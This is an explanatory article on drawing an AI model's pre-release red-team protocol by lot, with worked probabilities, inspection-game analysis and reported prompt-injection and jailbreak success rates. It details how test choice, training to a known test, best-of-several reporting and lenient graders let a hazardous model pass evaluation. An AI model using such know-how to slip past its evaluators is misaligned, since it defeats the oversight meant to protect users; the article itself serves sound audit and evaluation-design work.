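# Choosing an AI model's pre-release red-team test by lot, and how to report and analyse the draw

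## What is a randomly drawn pre-release test?

Red-teaming means testing an AI model by deliberately trying to make it behave harmfully. Developers, outside testers and government institutes do this before a model is released, and the findings help determine whether the release goes ahead. Someone has to choose which of many possible tests to run. For a randomly drawn pre-release test, the people in charge write down several complete test procedures in advance, then use a die or another random device to select the one the model must pass.

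The term "red-teaming" comes from military war games, in which American "blue teams" fought "red teams" playing the enemy. Computer security adopted it for staged break-ins, and AI took it from there. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes AI red-teaming as less clearly defined than the earlier kinds. Testers typically receive a list of things the model must not do, then prompt it repeatedly, changing tactics as they go. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, defines it as "adversarial probing of AI systems to identify vulnerabilities". Participants in a CSET workshop in December 2024 acknowledged that the field had no best practices for red-teaming, and a later CSET survey of red-teaming tools still found few established standards.

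### What a protocol fixes

Little about red-teaming is standardised, so a result is hard to interpret without knowing how the testers got it. A protocol is the full written procedure. It covers the attempts the testers make, the effort and access they have, how the answers are graded, and the threshold for passing, each of which can change the result.

The attempts depend on a threat model, which describes who might misuse the system, how, and with what consequences. CSET's survey gives the example of a bank that hires people to break into its own vault. The bank gives the team lockpicks and rope if it fears cat burglars, or personnel files if it fears someone persuading a clerk to open the door. A team given lockpicks may report that the vault is secure without testing whether a clerk could be persuaded to open it.

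What a test can show also depends on which version of the model testers receive. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) compares several versions that testers might receive. An early snapshot without safeguards helps to show what the model can do, but it does not represent the safety of the product that customers will use. The finished product does represent it, but customers already have the product by then. Testers' instructions also vary, with some testers free to choose what to explore and others given fixed topics and a fixed reporting format.

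Then someone has to decide which answers count as failures. In more than half of the 18 testing tools in CSET's survey, another AI model can do the grading. The survey found no tool that explicitly provided for human graders, and nothing in the documentation about how reliable the AI grades were.

The usual summary figure is the violation rate, which many publications call the attack success rate. It is the share of attempts under a protocol in which the model does what it should not. The release limit is the highest violation rate at which a model may be released. In June 2026, SC World, a security news site, reported two results for Anthropic's model Claude Fable that show how much the violation rate depends on the protocol. When testers posed offensive hacking tasks without trying to get round the safeguards, the safeguards blocked all of them. When an automated attacker had 400 turns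 and could rewind whenever the model blocked it, 5.4% of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic added that most of those tasks were simple and unlike real hacking. Still, under a release limit of 2%, the model would have passed the first protocol and failed the second.

### Who runs the test, and what the result decides

The developer runs most pre-release tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a public account of the tests before launch, states that the company ran most evaluations in-house. Outside evaluators also tested various iterations of the model, and Anthropic used their input in its risk determinations and its decision to launch.

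Outside testers work on different terms. Some are experts recruited by the developer. METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, assessed how far Claude Mythos 5.2 could automate AI research under an unpaid agreement, using Anthropic's API and some information from the company. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. This tested capability more than safeguards, but the same arrangement could cover either. Even with outside testers, the developer still decides much of what is tested. At OpenAI, according to Ahmad and colleagues, internal teams generally make the first decisions about which areas to test.

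Governments also test models before release when they have access to them. Britain's AI Security Institute has run several pre-deployment tests, but in September 2026 *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) described the first Anthropic pre-release evaluation that left the institute out. A month later, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) relayed a newspaper report that Washington had dropped its request that American developers not share unreleased models with the institute. The United States also has a voluntary scheme for measuring models' hacking ability. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported its completion in August.

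No published rule in these cases makes the release depend on one number alone. The developer weighs the red-team result along with many other factors. CSET warns against relying too heavily on the red-team result, because red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none. China does have a fixed limit. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for generative AI services in effect since November 2025, requires that at least 90% of a model's sampled answers be free of 31 listed kinds of risk, which limits the violation rate to 10%. The examples below use a fixed limit because it makes the effect of choosing the test much easier to see.

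### Letting a die choose

Random choice between tests has a standard example in statistics. A researcher with a favourite hypothesis can run any of six experiments, and might pick, perhaps without noticing, the one most likely to support it. To avoid this, the researcher numbers the experiments and rolls a die. The die shows a three, so the researcher runs the third experiment, and nobody ever runs the other five.

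The scenario applies to AI with little change. The developer takes the researcher's place, and the favourite hypothesis is "this model is safe to release". The six experiments become six protocols, and the list of them is the menu. The draw is the protocol selected by the roll. If the die shows a three, testers run protocol 3 exactly as written and apply its limit. A re-roll is a second roll made because someone disliked the first result or could not carry it out.

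No AI developer or government institute is publicly known to choose whole test protocols by lot. One may do so privately, since much testing happens out of public view. For example, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the US government had not released the framework, so outsiders cannot tell how it selects its tests. Public documents do describe some similar practices.

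The Chinese standard comes closest in practice. It calls for providers to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and refresh it at least once a month. An assessor then randomly selects at least 1,000 questions for human grading and at least 1,000 for grading by keywords or classification models. This makes it harder to hand-pick easy questions, but it does not vary the kind of attack, the access, the grading or the limit, which a draw between protocols would.

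*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes a different lottery, which selects the work to be audited while the audit procedure stays the same. Auditors inside AI organisations would check whether people still understand research that AI systems produce, and would select a portion of these audits at random so that trends over time are meaningful.

The closest theoretical proposal is in *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues. Their evaluator draws one task from a set, with equal probability for each, and scores the model on that task alone. A "task" can be a single prompt or an entire benchmark, so the mechanism could cover something as large as a protocol. The proposal is meant to address the worry that developers train their models for whatever test they expect. A developer has no reason to improve the model on anything outside a published,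 fixed set of tasks, but if the task is drawn by lot, the developer does best by training for the average of all the tasks it thinks might come up. Truong and colleagues prove this in a mathematical model and explore it in simulations built on an existing set of exam-style questions, but they did not try it on a real developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) addresses the same worry by keeping the test secret, asking companies not to view, retain or train on test material without the auditor's explicit consent. Neither work deals with the problem the die is meant to solve, which is that a developer may pick a lenient test for a finished model.

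### Two made-up audits

Two invented cases, versions A and B of one example, show what a draw does and does not settle.

In version A the menu has two protocols, and a fair coin picks between them. One makes 2,000 automated attempts to get harmful behaviour out of the model, while the other has human experts make 100. Suppose, unrealistically, that both measure the same violation rate, so that an expert's attempt is no likelier to succeed than an automated one. The release limit is 2%, and the model passes if the observed share of violations is no higher than that. Now take a model whose true rate is 3%, which makes it too dangerous to release. If attempts succeed or fail independently of one another, its chances are these:

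| | Automated protocol | Expert protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 2,000 | 100 |
| Most violations allowed for a pass | 40 | 2 |
| Chance that the 3% model passes | about 0.4% | about 42% |

The gap comes entirely from sample size. A model with a 3% rate produces about three violations in 100 attempts, and could easily produce only two by chance. In 2,000 attempts it produces about 60, and would almost never produce as few as 40 by chance.

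In version B, a die roll picks one of six protocols on the menu, which test for different things. A safe model passes all six. A hazardous model fails protocols 1, 2 and 3 and passes 4, 5 and 6. The result of each protocol doesn't depend on sampling luck, so protocol 2 will always catch the hazardous model and protocol 5 will always miss it.

A false pass is a hazardous model passing the test. In version B it happens whenever the die shows a four, five or six.

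An ancillary statistic is a part of the data whose probabilities do not depend on the unknown quantity of interest. For example, if a baseball scout tosses a coin after each of a batter's turns to decide whether to stay for another, the number of turns the scout watches does not depend on the batter's skill. The number still matters, because a .400 average over 100 turns is far better evidence of skill than a .400 average over five. The coin toss in version A is also ancillary. It selects the expert protocol half the time whether the model's violation rate is 1% or 10%, but readers still need to know whether the result rests on 100 attempts or 2,000. This assumes an honest draw. If the developer can rehearse the drawn protocol in private and demand a re-roll when the rehearsal goes badly, the protocol that testers finally run depends partly on how the model behaves, so it is no longer ancillary.

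A conditional analysis computes error rates only for the protocol that was drawn. If the coin in version A picks the experts, the chance of a false pass for the 3% model is 42%. An unconditional analysis averages error rates over every protocol the draw could have picked. In version A, this gives half of 42% plus half of 0.4%, or about 21%, whichever way the coin falls. The two analyses differ more in version B. The unconditional chance of a false pass is 50%, while the conditional chance is 0% for protocols 1 to 3 and 100% for protocols 4 to 6. An auditor who does not know which protocols the hazardous model would fail cannot tell which conditional chance applies.

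### Drawing, reporting and conditioning

An auditor can decide separately whether to draw the protocol at random, whether to report the draw, and whether to compute error rates given the draw.

Drawing the test by lot before the first attempt on the model prevents anyone with a stake in the result from choosing the test. Reporting the draw gives readers the information they need to check the audit. Whether to condition the analysis on the test drawn is a question statisticians have debated for decades. Those in favour argue, roughly, that experiments nobody ran are irrelevant to interpreting the actual one.

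Readers need to know that a die chose the test, even if the analysis leaves that fact out. The argument for conditioning, in its strict form, does leave it out, which is usually why people mistakenly conclude that the report need not mention the die. Readers who don't know there was a menu of tests cannot tell whether the protocol came from an honest first roll, was chosen by hand by the developer, or came from a fifth roll after four unwelcome ones.

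Even if the roll drops out of the calculation, it served its purpose, which was to stop the developer from choosing protocol 5.

An auditor who draws a test at random and publishes the draw does not also have to average over it, and thinking so is the opposite mistake. In version A, two auditors can both toss the coin in front of witnesses and print the menu and the outcome on the first page, yet one can give 42% as the chance of a false pass for the 3% model and the other 21%. They agree about how to choose a test and what to disclose, and disagree only about which number describes the risk that a hazardous model got through.

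## How can choosing the test bias a release decision?

Reasonable protocols can give the same model violation rates that differ more than a hundredfold, so whoever chooses the protocol can determine whether the model meets a 2% release limit. Developers can bias the release decision in four ways. They can pick a protocol they know the model passes, train the model for a protocol they know is coming, run several protocols and publish the best result, or unknowingly favour a protocol that suits the model.

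### One model, many violation rates

In June 2026 Anthropic published several tests of how well its model Claude Mythos 5 resists prompt injection, meaning malicious instructions hidden in material the model is working on, such as a web page. One test used a fixed set of attacks that had already worked on several models. The others used attackers that had refined their attempts through practice. Without added safeguards, the results were these:

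| Test of Mythos 5 | Tries per scenario | Tries that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of known attacks | up to 100 | 0.1% | 4.8% |
| Coding | 200 | 0.45% | 20% (8 of 40) |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 0.82% | 29% (4 of 14) |
| Browsing the web | 10 | 29.7% | 55% (71 of 129) |

If a 2% limit applied to single tries, Mythos 5 would pass three of these tests and fail the browsing test badly. If it applied to scenarios, the model would fail all four. The results also depend on the safeguards. In browsing, the safeguards then in use cut the share of successful tries from 29.7% to 6.5%, and an updated set cut it to zero. In coding, safeguards lowered the share of successful tries slightly, to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with a success rose from 8 to 11, a rise that Anthropic found could easily be chance. Even so, the coding safeguards would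 seem slightly helpful to someone shown only the tries and harmful to someone shown only the scenarios.

An earlier model had an even wider gap. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's February 2026 system card, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a coding environment, but that when it operated a graphical interface, attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time by the 200th attempt.

Test results can also differ widely when nobody uses a special attack. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 on conversations about suicide and self-harm. The model gave harmless answers to 99.3% of risky single questions, but responded appropriately in only 60% (±14 points) of longer conversations. With the system prompt (the standing instructions) of Anthropic's own chat product, the figure for longer conversations rose to 94%. Single questions and conversations had different pass criteria, so length does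 not explain the whole gap between them. The rise to 94% is easier to interpret because both figures come from the longer conversations.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain why nobody should compare rates like these without checking what they measure. An attack success rate estimates some quantity, called the estimand, and changing how testers count successes can change the estimand. One published comparison gave a new attack method 392 tries at each request and counted the most promising answer, but gave an established method a single try. The reported success rates were 89% for the new method and 31% for the established one. If a request works only once in a hundred tries, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to judging one medical treatment by two-year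 survival and another by three-year survival.

They also sent undisguised harmful requests to a Llama 2 model, 50 times each. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 31% for the same requests and model, with one try per request and a slightly different grader.

Developers' own reports are also hard to compare. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that attackers had a 2.0% chance of succeeding against Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts on a prompt-injection benchmark. OpenAI reported that its model Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its own set of tests for hacking assistance. The two companies tested different behaviour, used different attacks, and counted different things, so the 8.5% of requests that Astra did not refuse does not show that it is four times as easy to misuse as Opus 5.

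### Picking a protocol the model passes

Version B of the running example shows the simplest kind of bias. The developer runs all six protocols in private and learns that the model passes only 4, 5 and 6. The developer then names protocol 5 as the official test, has testers run it exactly as written, and publishes a genuine pass. A developer who chooses the test this way can get a hazardous model like this one through the test every time.

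The pass also gives no evidence about whether the model is hazardous. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures evidence by dividing the probability of the result if the model is hazardous by its probability if the model is safe. Here the model is certain to pass in either case, so the ratio is 1. A reader who thought there was a 20% chance that the model was hazardous should still think so after the pass.

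A reader who doesn't know how the developer chose the test may wrongly lower the 20% probability that the model is hazardous to about 11%. A pass would justify that reduction if the developer had picked blindly, because a hazardous model would then have passed only half the time. It doesn't justify it here, because the developer's choice carried no risk that the model would fail.

The developer can bias the decision without knowing the results. In version A, it only has to notice that the expert protocol makes far fewer attempts, which gives the 3% model a 42% chance of a false pass instead of 0.4%. Kaur applies this to rare harms. Suppose a test of 520 prompts produces no violations. That result is 0.77 times as likely if the true violation rate is 0.1% as it is if the rate is 0.05%, so it barely favours the lower rate. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is about 0.07, and the same result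 strongly favours the lower rate. A developer worried about a rare but catastrophic behaviour could therefore choose a respectable-looking benchmark and be fairly sure of a clean result whether the true rate was 0.1% or 0.05%.

More skilful attackers do not automatically fix this. In another of Kaur's examples, with invented rates, a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones, so failing to break a model is no evidence of whether it is safe. If the campaign instead broke 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones, a failure would be nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. A developer can therefore choose a protocol that looks harsh because its attack success rate is high, but that separates safe models from hazardous ones poorly.

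Hiring outside testers helps only if they control the choice of test. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that rely on non-public information. It recommends standard terms of engagement to stop companies shopping for favourable auditors, and says auditors should be able to define the metrics. An honest draw would take the choice of protocol away from the developer, provided the developer had not filled the list of candidate protocols with easy ones.

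### Training for a known test

Even when someone else chooses the protocol, a developer who knows the choice in advance can bias the result by training the model to pass. Suppose a regulator announces that every model must pass protocol 2. The developer collects attempts like those in protocol 2, trains the model to refuse them, and repeats until it passes. Protocol 2 hasn't changed, but it no longer catches this model, which may still fail protocols 1 and 3.

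Evidence from a test of quality, not safety, suggests that such training can raise a score without much general improvement. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes between two anonymous answers. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a model on the same budget, varying only the share of training data that came from the Arena. When that share went from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test set built to resemble the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefit on other tasks was limited. Scores on a safety protocol might respond differently, but Truong and colleagues' point about fixed, published tests applies to both kinds of test.

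A test can also favour some models over others. For its coding test, Anthropic used an automated attacker that had been refined against earlier models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, before it was used on the new one. Anthropic said that the attacker's success rate against Sonnet 4.6 should therefore be higher and was not directly comparable. A new model may do better in such a test partly because the attacker was not refined against it.

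Training for the test is hard to separate from fixing the model. Red-teamers find a weakness, the developer repairs it, and someone tries the same attack again, which is much of what red-teaming is for. OpenAI retested GPT-6 Astra on jailbreaks (ways round a model's safeguards) found in earlier testing, and also ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers. The retests can show that known weaknesses have been fixed, but only the new rounds could find others. Similarly, Anthropic says its alignment tests of Mythos 5 did not use the prompts or tools it uses in training, except where marked. Drawing the protocol by lot after training would serve the same purpose, since the developer could not know which one to train for.

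### Running several tests and publishing the best

Here the developer doesn't need to know in advance what the model will pass. It runs a test, and if the model fails, it runs another and doesn't report the first. Even if each run is honest, publishing only one of them introduces bias. If the developer in version A can repeat the expert protocol with fresh attempts each time, the 3% model's chance of at least one pass rises from 42% with one run to 66% with two, 80% with three and 93% with five.

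Singh and colleagues documented this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena. They combined data on about two million of the Arena's head-to-head votes with a scrape of its traffic from January to March 2025. Some companies privately tested many unreleased variants and did not have to publish all the scores. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10.

To see what a company could gain, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them in the ranking. That gap is well within the margins of error, which were about 20 points either way, but a company that can submit twice and publish once can still keep the score that came out higher by chance. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality, in which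 case publishing the higher score is partly choosing a better model.

Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. The experiment with identical copies does not depend on their views about the Arena, though it used only one pair. A bigger difference from a release decision is that the companies tried many models on one test, while a developer seeking a pass might try one model on many tests. The same kind of bias arises in both cases, because the best of several noisy scores is on average higher than any single one.

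Nobody knows how common this is in safety testing. Singh and colleagues could count private variants because the Arena served them to the public, which made it possible to find them by scraping. Outsiders can't count red-team exercises that a developer runs internally and never mentions. Choosing the test by lot would not help if the developer could keep redrawing in private.

### Leaning towards a pass without meaning to

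A team can bias the release decision without hiding anything. Suppose the experts in version A find three violations in 100 attempts, one more than the limit allows. The team rereads those three answers, decides that one was borderline and harmless, and records a pass. If the experts had found only two, nobody would have reread the other 98 answers for missed violations. Each decision looks careful, but the team looks only for mistakes that count against the model. If the team always clears one violation when the count is exactly three, the 3% model's chance of passing rises from 42% to about 65%.

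There seems to be no direct study of unconscious preference among red-teamers, but there is good evidence of how much such a preference could change a result. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave the same model answers to eight automated graders from published research. For 520 answers from a Llama 3 model, the violation rate was 1.9% with one grader and 7.7% with another. A human reader put it at 5.0%. Under a 2% limit, the model would pass with the first grader and fail with the second.

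Some of the differences between graders were errors. The grader with the highest rate flagged 34 answers that the human reader did not count, and 32 of them appeared to be refusals. Other differences came from judgement, such as whether an obviously absurd fake news story is harmful. The rate also depended on the scoring cutoff. Across 1,040 answers from two models, one grader's rate was 4.6% if scores of three or more out of five counted, and 1.3% if only fives did. One of the researchers did all the human labelling, so the human figures are only a reference point.

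Wan and colleagues also reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five contained an original definition of harm, while 23 contained none. Most of the others used a definition from earlier work or left the grader to decide what counted as harm. A team can therefore end up with a lenient standard without intending to.

A grader's errors can matter as much as the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula for the rate a grader will report on average:

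reported rate = (share of real violations caught × true rate) + (share of harmless answers wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

In their example, half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the grader judges 80% of each system's answers correctly. But it reports a success rate of 46% for one system and 60% for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each. For version A, the formula gives a reported rate of 1.8% when the true rate is 3%, if the grader catches only 60% of real violations and never flags a harmless answer. This raises the model's chance of passing the 2,000-attempt protocol from about 0.4% to about 78%. Larger samples don't correct the error, because they only estimate the incorrect rate more precisely.

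These errors affect deployment decisions because, according to *When Scanners Lie* (2026), people often treat the attack success rate as a measure of a system's security, and it influences whether they deploy the system. Drawing the protocol at random would remove any bias towards one protocol, but each protocol would have to specify its grader and cutoff before the draw.

### Why a developer may be right to choose

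The developer usually knows more about its model than anyone else, and it can use that knowledge to choose a harder test. In version B, someone who knows all six results and wants to catch the hazardous model can choose protocol 2 and catch it every time, while a fair die would catch it only half the time. The objection to letting the developer choose is about its motives. If the developer is conscientious, replacing its judgement with a die can make the test less likely to catch a hazardous model.

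Anthropic used expertise this way in its browsing test. The company warned that fixed sets of known attacks can give a "false sense of security", and it periodically moved the test to harder environments and stronger attacks as newer models did well on the old ones. The current version produced the 29.7% figure, by far the worst in the table above. Anthropic published it and built the updated safeguards in response. If the company had wanted only a reassuring number, it could have stopped at the fixed benchmark, where single attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time.

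Anthropic later dropped that fixed benchmark because its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases, so the results no longer distinguished them. The replacement had more varied and realistic scenarios, and Anthropic reported success within 15 attempts instead of 100. For Mythos 5, the headline figure went from 4.8% to 2.6%. Anthropic gave a good reason for the switch, although a suspicious reader could object that the new test had fewer attempts and produced a lower number. The comparison with rivals also did not obviously favour Anthropic, which tested its own models without additional safeguards and rival models through their public services, which may have had some.

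Developers sometimes omit a test for practical reasons. Anthropic had previously published results from a live contest in which outsiders attacked its latest models, but it left them out for Opus 5 because it was still setting up the contest. Other tests are so large that a developer can hardly organise them before every release. NIST, the US standards agency, described a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts on 13 models.

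Protocols may also disagree because they measure different risks, so averaging their results is questionable. A company that uses a model only to write code has little reason to care how it handles hostile web pages. For the self-harm conversations, the 94% figure is relevant to people using Anthropic's chat product, while the 60% figure matters more to a business building its own product on the bare model. A developer choosing between them has to decide whose safety is in question, and may have a good reason for its choice. OpenAI takes some of its test requests from actual use of its products, which most outsiders can't access.

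Evidence that developers have discretion does not show that they abuse it. Even the Arena findings show only what companies did and how they could benefit, not why they did it. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that developers often finish with several candidate models and have to choose one, and that the leaderboard's problems may have built up gradually through concessions to large companies.

Readers can't easily tell from a result whether the developer chose the test in good faith. A developer that chose protocol 5 because it believes that protocol covers the most serious risk would publish the same pass as one that chose it because it knows the model fails protocols 1, 2 and 3.

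## How much does a random draw reduce that bias?

In version B, rolling a die to choose the protocol, instead of letting the developer choose it, cuts the hazardous model's chance of a false pass from 100% to 50%. An auditor can reduce that chance further by drawing several protocols and requiring the model to pass them all. The size of the further reduction depends on how many protocols on the menu would catch the hazard, which auditors rarely know.

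### The chance of a false pass

Suppose the menu has M protocols, a hazardous model fails h of them, and the auditor draws K different ones at random. The model gets through only if all K come from the M − h protocols that it passes. Write C(M, K) for the number of ways to choose K things from M. Every set of K protocols is equally likely, so

chance of a false pass = C(M − h, K) / C(M, K)

With two draws in version B there are 15 possible pairs, and the hazardous model passes both tests in three of them (4 and 5, 4 and 6, 5 and 6), so the chance of a false pass is 1/5. With three draws there are 20 possible trios, and the model passes all three tests only in the trio of 4, 5 and 6, so the chance falls to 1/20. If the auditor put each protocol back on the menu before drawing again, the chance with three draws would be 1/8, because some draws would repeat a test the model had already passed.

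The same menu does much less against a hazard that fewer protocols catch:

| Protocols drawn | Model fails 3 of 6 | Model fails 2 of 6 | Model fails 1 of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| 2 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1/20 | 1/5 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 0 | 1/15 | 1/3 |

When only one protocol catches the hazard, the chance of a false pass reduces to 1 − K/M, so the auditor has to run nearly the whole menu to make it small. On a menu of 20, getting it down to 5% takes 19 draws. If ten of the 20 would catch the hazard, four draws are enough. Drawing a few protocols by lot will therefore usually catch a broad weakness but miss a narrow one that only a specialised protocol would find.

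Adding easy protocols to the menu has a similar effect. If the developer in version B persuades the auditor to add six, the hazardous model passes a single draw 3/4 of the time, and passes all three of three draws 38% of the time instead of 5%.

All of this assumes that a given protocol always gives the same answer, unlike the two in version A.

### What a pass is worth after a draw

The ratio Kaur used to measure evidence is easier to read here when inverted, as the chance that a safe model passes divided by the chance that a hazardous model passes. A safe model in version B always passes, so after an honest draw the ratio is one divided by the chance that the hazardous model passes. The ratio is 2 for one draw, 5 for two and 20 for three. If the hazardous model fails only one of the six protocols, the ratio is 1.2 for one draw and 2 for three.

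If three protocols catch the hazard, a reader who starts with a 20% suspicion that the model is hazardous should lower it to about 1% after three draws. If only one protocol catches it, three draws lower the suspicion only to 11%. A single draw would lower it at least that far if three protocols caught the hazard.

Someone who doesn't know how many protocols a hazardous model would fail has to average the chances of a pass, not the ratios. If the model is equally likely to fail three protocols or one, it passes all three draws with probability (1/20 + 1/2)/2, or 27.5%, and the ratio is about 3.6. Averaging the ratios 20 and 2 would give 11, which makes the pass look three times as informative as it is. Most of the doubt that remains after a pass comes from the possibility of a narrow hazard, which only one protocol would detect.

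Drawing more protocols also raises the chance that a safe model fails one by accident. If a safe model has a 5% chance of failing each protocol, and the failures are independent, it fails at least one of three drawn protocols about 14% of the time.

### Inspection games

In version B, the hazard stays the same whatever the auditor does, but in practice a developer who expects a particular test can fix what that test would find and leave the rest. Game theorists study such contests as inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether someone is following rules they have an incentive to break (von Stengel, 2014, *Recursive Inspection Games*). The field began with arms control in the 1960s. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later uses, including auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

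*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) describes a very simple inspection game. A citizen gains something from a crime and pays a penalty if an inspector catches it. The inspector pays for each inspection and earns a reward for each crime found. If the inspector always inspected, the citizen would not commit the crime and the inspections would be wasted money. If the inspector then stopped, the citizen would profit from the crime again. No fixed pair of choices is stable, so both sides have to randomise. The inspector inspects with a probability equal to the citizen's gain divided by the penalty, so that the citizen expects neither to gain nor to lose from the crime. With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 5, that is one time in five. The crime rate settles at the cost of an inspection divided by the reward for a catch, so a heavier penalty reduces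 the number of inspections without changing the crime rate.

An auditor of AI models usually has to decide which test to run, since some test will happen anyway. For example, a model might have two possible hazards, and its developer might have time to fix only one. The auditor can run only one of two protocols. Protocol A catches hazard 1 with probability 0.9 and hazard 2 with probability 0.1. Protocol B catches hazard 1 with probability 0.2 and hazard 2 with probability 0.8.

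If the developer knows A is coming, it fixes hazard 1 and leaves hazard 2, which A catches only a tenth of the time. If it knows B is coming, it leaves hazard 1, which B catches a fifth of the time. With a fixed choice, the auditor can therefore guarantee at most a 0.2 probability of catching the remaining hazard.

Now let the auditor draw A with probability p and B otherwise. The chances of detection are

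hazard 1: 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.7p

hazard 2: 0.1p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.7p

Raising p helps against hazard 1 and hurts against hazard 2, so the guarantee is highest where the two chances are equal. That happens when 1.4p = 0.6, which gives p = 3/7 and makes both chances 0.5.

| Auditor's policy | Catches hazard 1 | Catches hazard 2 | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
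| Always B | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Fair coin | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| A with probability 3/7 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

No other lottery can guarantee a detection probability above 0.5, because the developer can randomise too. If the developer leaves one of the two hazards in place, choosing each with probability 1/2, A catches it with probability (0.9 + 0.1)/2 and B with probability (0.2 + 0.8)/2, so every auditor policy catches it with probability 0.5. Von Stengel's general formulas for games of this size give the same answer.

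A fair coin achieves 0.45, which is most of the benefit, and using one doesn't require knowing the four probabilities. This is useful in practice because nobody has measured such probabilities with much precision for real red-team protocols. The 0.5 describes the audit only before the draw. If the draw selects A, the chance of detecting hazard 2 is only 0.1.

### The die against other ways of choosing

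An auditor who can run every protocol doesn't need a random draw. Running all six in version B always catches the hazardous model. In the two-protocol game, running both would catch hazard 1 with probability 0.92 and hazard 2 with probability 0.82, if the two tests' errors are independent. The drawbacks are cost and false alarms. A safe model with a 5% chance of failing each protocol by accident would fail at least one of six about 26% of the time, and the auditor might come under pressure to relax the limits. When some protocols are cheap and others expensive, it makes sense to run all the cheap ones and draw lots for the rest. In version A, an auditor who could run the 2,000-attempt protocol every time would do worse by tossing a coin, because the coin might select the weaker test.

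With a published fixed test, results are comparable across models and developers know what they have to meet. A draw loses some of this, because two models released in the same month may have faced different protocols. The benefit of a draw depends on whether developers exploit the fixed choice. If they do, the draw raises the guarantee in the two-protocol game from 0.2 to 0.5. If they don't, and the two hazards are equally common, the draw adds nothing, because always using A, always using B and every lottery between them catch half of the hazards.

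Leaving the choice to an expert auditor is harder to argue against. Suppose the auditor has good reason to think that hazard 1 is 80% likely and hazard 2 only 20%. Running A then catches the hazard with probability 0.74, compared with 0.5 for the lottery. In general, a lottery's chance of detection is a weighted average of the chances of the protocols in it, so it can't exceed the chance of the best one. An auditor with settled probabilities can therefore always find one protocol that does at least as well as any draw. For this reason, Bayesian statisticians, who begin from such probabilities, see no need to randomise decisions.

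The argument fails when the probabilities depend on what the auditor will do. A developer who can predict that the auditor will choose A fixes hazard 1, and the 80% becomes zero. The auditor's expertise may make the choice easier to predict, since other experts can reason the same way. Outsiders also can't check whether an auditor paid by the developer chose A out of conviction, whereas they can check a witnessed die roll.

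An auditor can instead use expertise to set the odds of the draw. An auditor who draws A with probability 4/7 has a 0.6 chance of catching hazard 1 and a 0.4 chance of catching hazard 2. If the 80% belief is right, the overall chance of detection is 0.56. If the developer has outguessed the auditor, the chance is still 0.4, compared with 0.1 for an auditor who always runs A.

### Publish the odds and hide the outcome

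The auditor loses nothing by announcing the 3/7 probability in advance, because a developer who knows the odds still faces a 0.5 chance of detection whichever hazard it leaves. Announcing the odds can even help. Von Stengel, building on work by Michael Maschler in the 1960s, analyses an inspector who publicly commits to a "roulette wheel" that decides, with a probability anyone can verify, whether an inspection takes place. The inspector uses the same odds as in the ordinary game but does better, because the other side now obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain. In the ordinary game, some violations have to occur, or the inspector would stop inspecting. Committing to the wheel means the inspector keeps inspecting even when there are no violations. Violations begin once the inspections run out, so an audit scheme that relied on this effect would need the budget to keep drawing.

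Deterrence also needs a penalty. If the developer could fix both hazards at some extra cost, it will do so when the chance of detection multiplied by the cost of failing the test exceeds the cost of the fix. Failing has to cost more than five times as much as the fix if the developer knows that B is coming, but only more than twice as much with the 3/7 draw. If failing means only a quiet retest, neither scheme deters much.

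Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated what happens when a company learns the outcome of a draw too soon. Their lottery picks audit dates instead of tests. A company reports a figure between 0 and 1 in each of 12 rounds, which could represent six years of half-yearly reports. The auditor picks four rounds at random and compares the reported figures with the true ones. In one strategy, the company adds 0.05 to the true figure in every round it knows the auditor won't check. Each report is based on 1,000 cases, and the auditor's tolerance for that sample size is about 0.03, so auditing an inflated report exposes it.

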